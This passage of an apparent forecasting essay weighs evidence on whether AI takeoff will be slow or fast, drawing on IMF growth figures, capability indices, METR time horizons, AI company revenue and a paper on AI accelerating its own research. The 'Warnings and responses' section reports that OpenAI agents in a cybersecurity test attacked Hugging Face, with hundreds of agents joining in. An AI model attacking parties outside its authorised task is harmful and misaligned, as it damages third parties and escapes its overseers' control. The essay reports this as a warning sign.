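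AI already affects these figures, but mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it never does any useful work. The IMF thought investment in AI was offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East, and it raised its forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called this investment a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%.

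Christiano's argument depends on what AI produces, and there is much less evidence of that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

A slow takeoff is still possible, but only if explosive growth doesn't begin too soon. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, output would have to grow at the rates shown in the table from 2028 onwards to double in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

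| First one-year doubling begins | Four years before it | Growth needed each year from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 81% |
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 37% |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 25% |
| January 2032 | 2028–2031 | 19% |

The first row would technically count as slow, but growth would jump from 3.4% to 81% from one year to the next. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause a one-year doubling by 2030 must therefore expect either a fast takeoff or an extraordinary boom that starts within about a year.

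### What AI systems can do

Measures of capability show rapid and fairly steady progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI test results into one score. Epoch AI put the best score at 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and at 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It also found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 17-point gain would take 1.2 years, and it took about 1.1. By Grace's method, the discontinuity is less than two months, far below the ten-year threshold for a substantial one.

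Epoch estimated that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that earlier rate, the one-year gain from GPT-5 to Astra would have taken a little over two years. That is still far from a substantial discontinuity, but a forecaster who had extended the old trend would have underestimated progress every year since.

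METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland settled on 4.5. They made the revision partly because METR had updated its method and partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 raises the horizon's growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold.

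Time-horizon measurements may no longer detect a jump. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. If the next model reached 1,000 hours, the same tests would show little more than that it had also passed 16. A smooth record up to 16 hours is good evidence about progress so far, but the largest jumps that Yudkowsky worried about would come later.

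Takeoff can't yet be classified by its duration, because nobody has built the superintelligence that would mark its end. Its starting point is also disputed. If AI reached roughly human level with o3, takeoff has already lasted almost two years, which rules out a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale of minutes to days. A takeoff measured from the arrival of an Automated Coder would not start until mid-2028 on Kokotajlo's median forecast, and it could still take only a week.

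### Warnings and responses

The record looks fairly soft by Kokotajlo's five conditions, because people have had warnings and many are worried. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI said in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a planned release. Six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Anthropic has warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. People noticed the danger, but these responses are not evidence that anyone could stop a more capable system in time.

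### AI revenue as an early sign

Revenue could give an earlier sign than world output. Under a test Christiano proposed in 2023, takeoff is slow if general AI systems generate tens of trillions of dollars in annual revenue before explosive growth, and fast if they generate less. His range for the fast view started at what ten people in a basement might make.

He thought such systems were on track to earn $10 billion a year within two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue has since far exceeded that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue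 Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Both articles rely on an unnamed person.

Together these unaudited figures come to $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year. World output is well over $100 trillion, so the two companies' revenue equals about 0.1% of it. Later news barely changes that share. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue somewhat above its third-quarter rate, but with no growth in two months.

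Revenue has now passed $100 billion, which takes it through four of the six tenfold ranges in Christiano's calculation. By that calculation, a forecaster who began with a 30% chance of fast takeoff should cut it to about 13%. If the ranges run up to $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, a more generous limit that Christiano was willing to accept, the figure is about 16%.

Christiano's critic suggested that AI short of AGI might become about as important as cars or the internet, then level off. Christiano asked what principle would let AI earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. The question is fair, but AI companies' revenue of $100 billion a year is too low to answer it. Christiano also allowed that someone with very short timelines could expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about today's systems, because those systems would have no time to grow. Kokotajlo's position is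 close to this, so more revenue in 2026 gives him little reason to change his mind.

### How fast that revenue is growing

In Christiano's toy model, takeoff is fast if AI output more than about triples each year. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled, Anthropic's grew about twelvefold, and their combined revenue grew between five- and sixfold. If AI output kept growing at the combined rate, takeoff would be fast.

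The latest growth figures are lower. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each grew by a little under 50% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue slightly less than fivefold over a year. Anthropic's had grown by 144% in the previous quarter. Anthropic tells investors in its filing not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October and November, which suggests that even threefold annual growth may be hard to sustain.

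The table shows what growth at either rate would mean if people produce a constant $100 trillion a year and AI now produces $0.1 trillion.

| Years from now | AI output, growing threefold | World growth that year | AI output, growing fivefold | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 trillion | 0.2% | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% |
| 2 | $0.9 trillion | 0.6% | $2.5 trillion | 2% |
| 3 | $2.7 trillion | 2% | $13 trillion | 10% |
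| 4 | $8 trillion | 5% | $63 trillion | 44% |
| 5 | $24 trillion | 15% | $313 trillion | 154% |
| 6 | $73 trillion | 39% | – | – |

With fivefold growth, the first one-year doubling begins in about 3.6 years, around the middle of 2030, and takeoff is fast. With threefold growth, it begins in about 6.3 years, and takeoff is on the boundary between fast and slow. Takeoff becomes slow if people's own output also grows by 3% a year. In both cases AI adds very little to world growth next year, so the IMF's ordinary figures fit both.

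Christiano's revenue test gives roughly the same result as his output test here. With threefold growth, AI revenue exceeds $10 trillion a year for about two years before the one-year doubling begins, compared with only about nine months with fivefold growth.

### Why revenue is a poor substitute for output

The toy model is about what AI produces, and revenue can overstate or understate that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI companies' revenue will be only a small share of the value they create, and cites experiments by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which chatbots were worth far more to users than companies earned from them. But GDP counts a company's revenue only after subtracting what it pays other firms for services such as rented computing, so $108 billion of revenue adds less than that to measured output.

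Falling prices can also hide growth in AI use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If a company halves its price and its customers use twice as much AI, its revenue stays the same.

The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The total also leaves out every other AI company, and any work that AI does for its own developers, because no customer pays for it. For example, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

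Christiano foresaw this last problem and suggested that cost might be a more robust measure than revenue, especially if technology companies reinvest most of what their AI produces. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's were about $21 billion, if the reported operating loss of $10.9 billion is right. At that rate, their combined expenses are over $150 billion a year, about 40% more than their revenue but less than 0.2% of world output.

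### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these projections assume that AI keeps growing at a constant rate. That assumption would fail if AI began to accelerate its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors tried to estimate how close AI was to a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as one in which its capabilities improve faster and faster even if companies stop adding researchers and computing power.

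Their condition follows a loop in which better AI makes researchers more productive, more productive research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three links, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is more than 1.

They put the strength of the link from research to algorithms at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year. For the link from algorithms to capability they use 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. The remaining link therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

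To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They found no conclusive evidence that AI was speeding up engineers in early 2025. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below 15%. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point should be lower still.

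They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. This reading is reasonable but sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they review has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough to pass it. On the other hand, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort was growing much faster than threefold, each unit of effort was achieving less, and the threshold should be higher.

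An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose Claude made engineers twice as fast over the first 12 points and doubled their speed again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but the rate over the last four points would be 19%, above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect is probably rising, so the past average is a weak guide to the next model.

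Other evidence suggests that research has sped up but doesn't show by how much. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But a company can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, particularly if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

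The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could get much better at the first while making little progress on the second. After the o3 announcement, one commenter described something similar as "narrow AGI", a system at human level in coding and mathematics that could lead to superintelligence without anyone first building a fully general AI. In that case takeoff would probably be fast by the output definition, because AI would have little economic use until just before takeoff.

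But a narrow acceleration might not last. If training an AI depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up for a while, then slows as the other becomes the bottleneck. The paper calls this a growth spurt. On the Epoch index, the start of a growth spurt could look like the start of a takeoff.

### Whether the gradualists were right

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that the gradualists were right if they meant that AI would improve smoothly. Each generation has been somewhat better than the last, and no single project has left the others far behind. Hanson's 2008 doubts that a machine would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful look justified so far.

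The revenue figures also partly support Christiano's claim that imperfect versions of a powerful technology are worth a lot. Yudkowsky doubted this, but AI short of AGI now earns more than $100 billion a year. He could still reply that language models aren't early versions of the AI he has in mind, in which case their revenue would be weak evidence of how valuable its real predecessors will be.

The same evidence doesn't show that takeoff will be slow by Christiano's own test. He expected AI to produce growth of about 50% a year before it produced 100%, and world output is still growing at about 3%. AI revenue would have to rise almost a hundredfold just to reach $10 trillion. That may happen before superintelligence arrives, but steady scores on an index don't show that it will.

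Each year without a sudden jump is also modest evidence against a hard takeoff, but the strongest test would come in the years just before superintelligence. Christiano compared the dispute to one between Alice, who thinks the world will end on a fixed date, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Each day the world survives makes Bob's view a little less likely, though he could still be right on the last day. If steady gains in capability lead to superintelligence in 2029, and output then doubles within a year after growing at 3% a year until then, the gradualists who predicted smooth progress will have been right, but those who predicted a four-year doubling will have been wrong.
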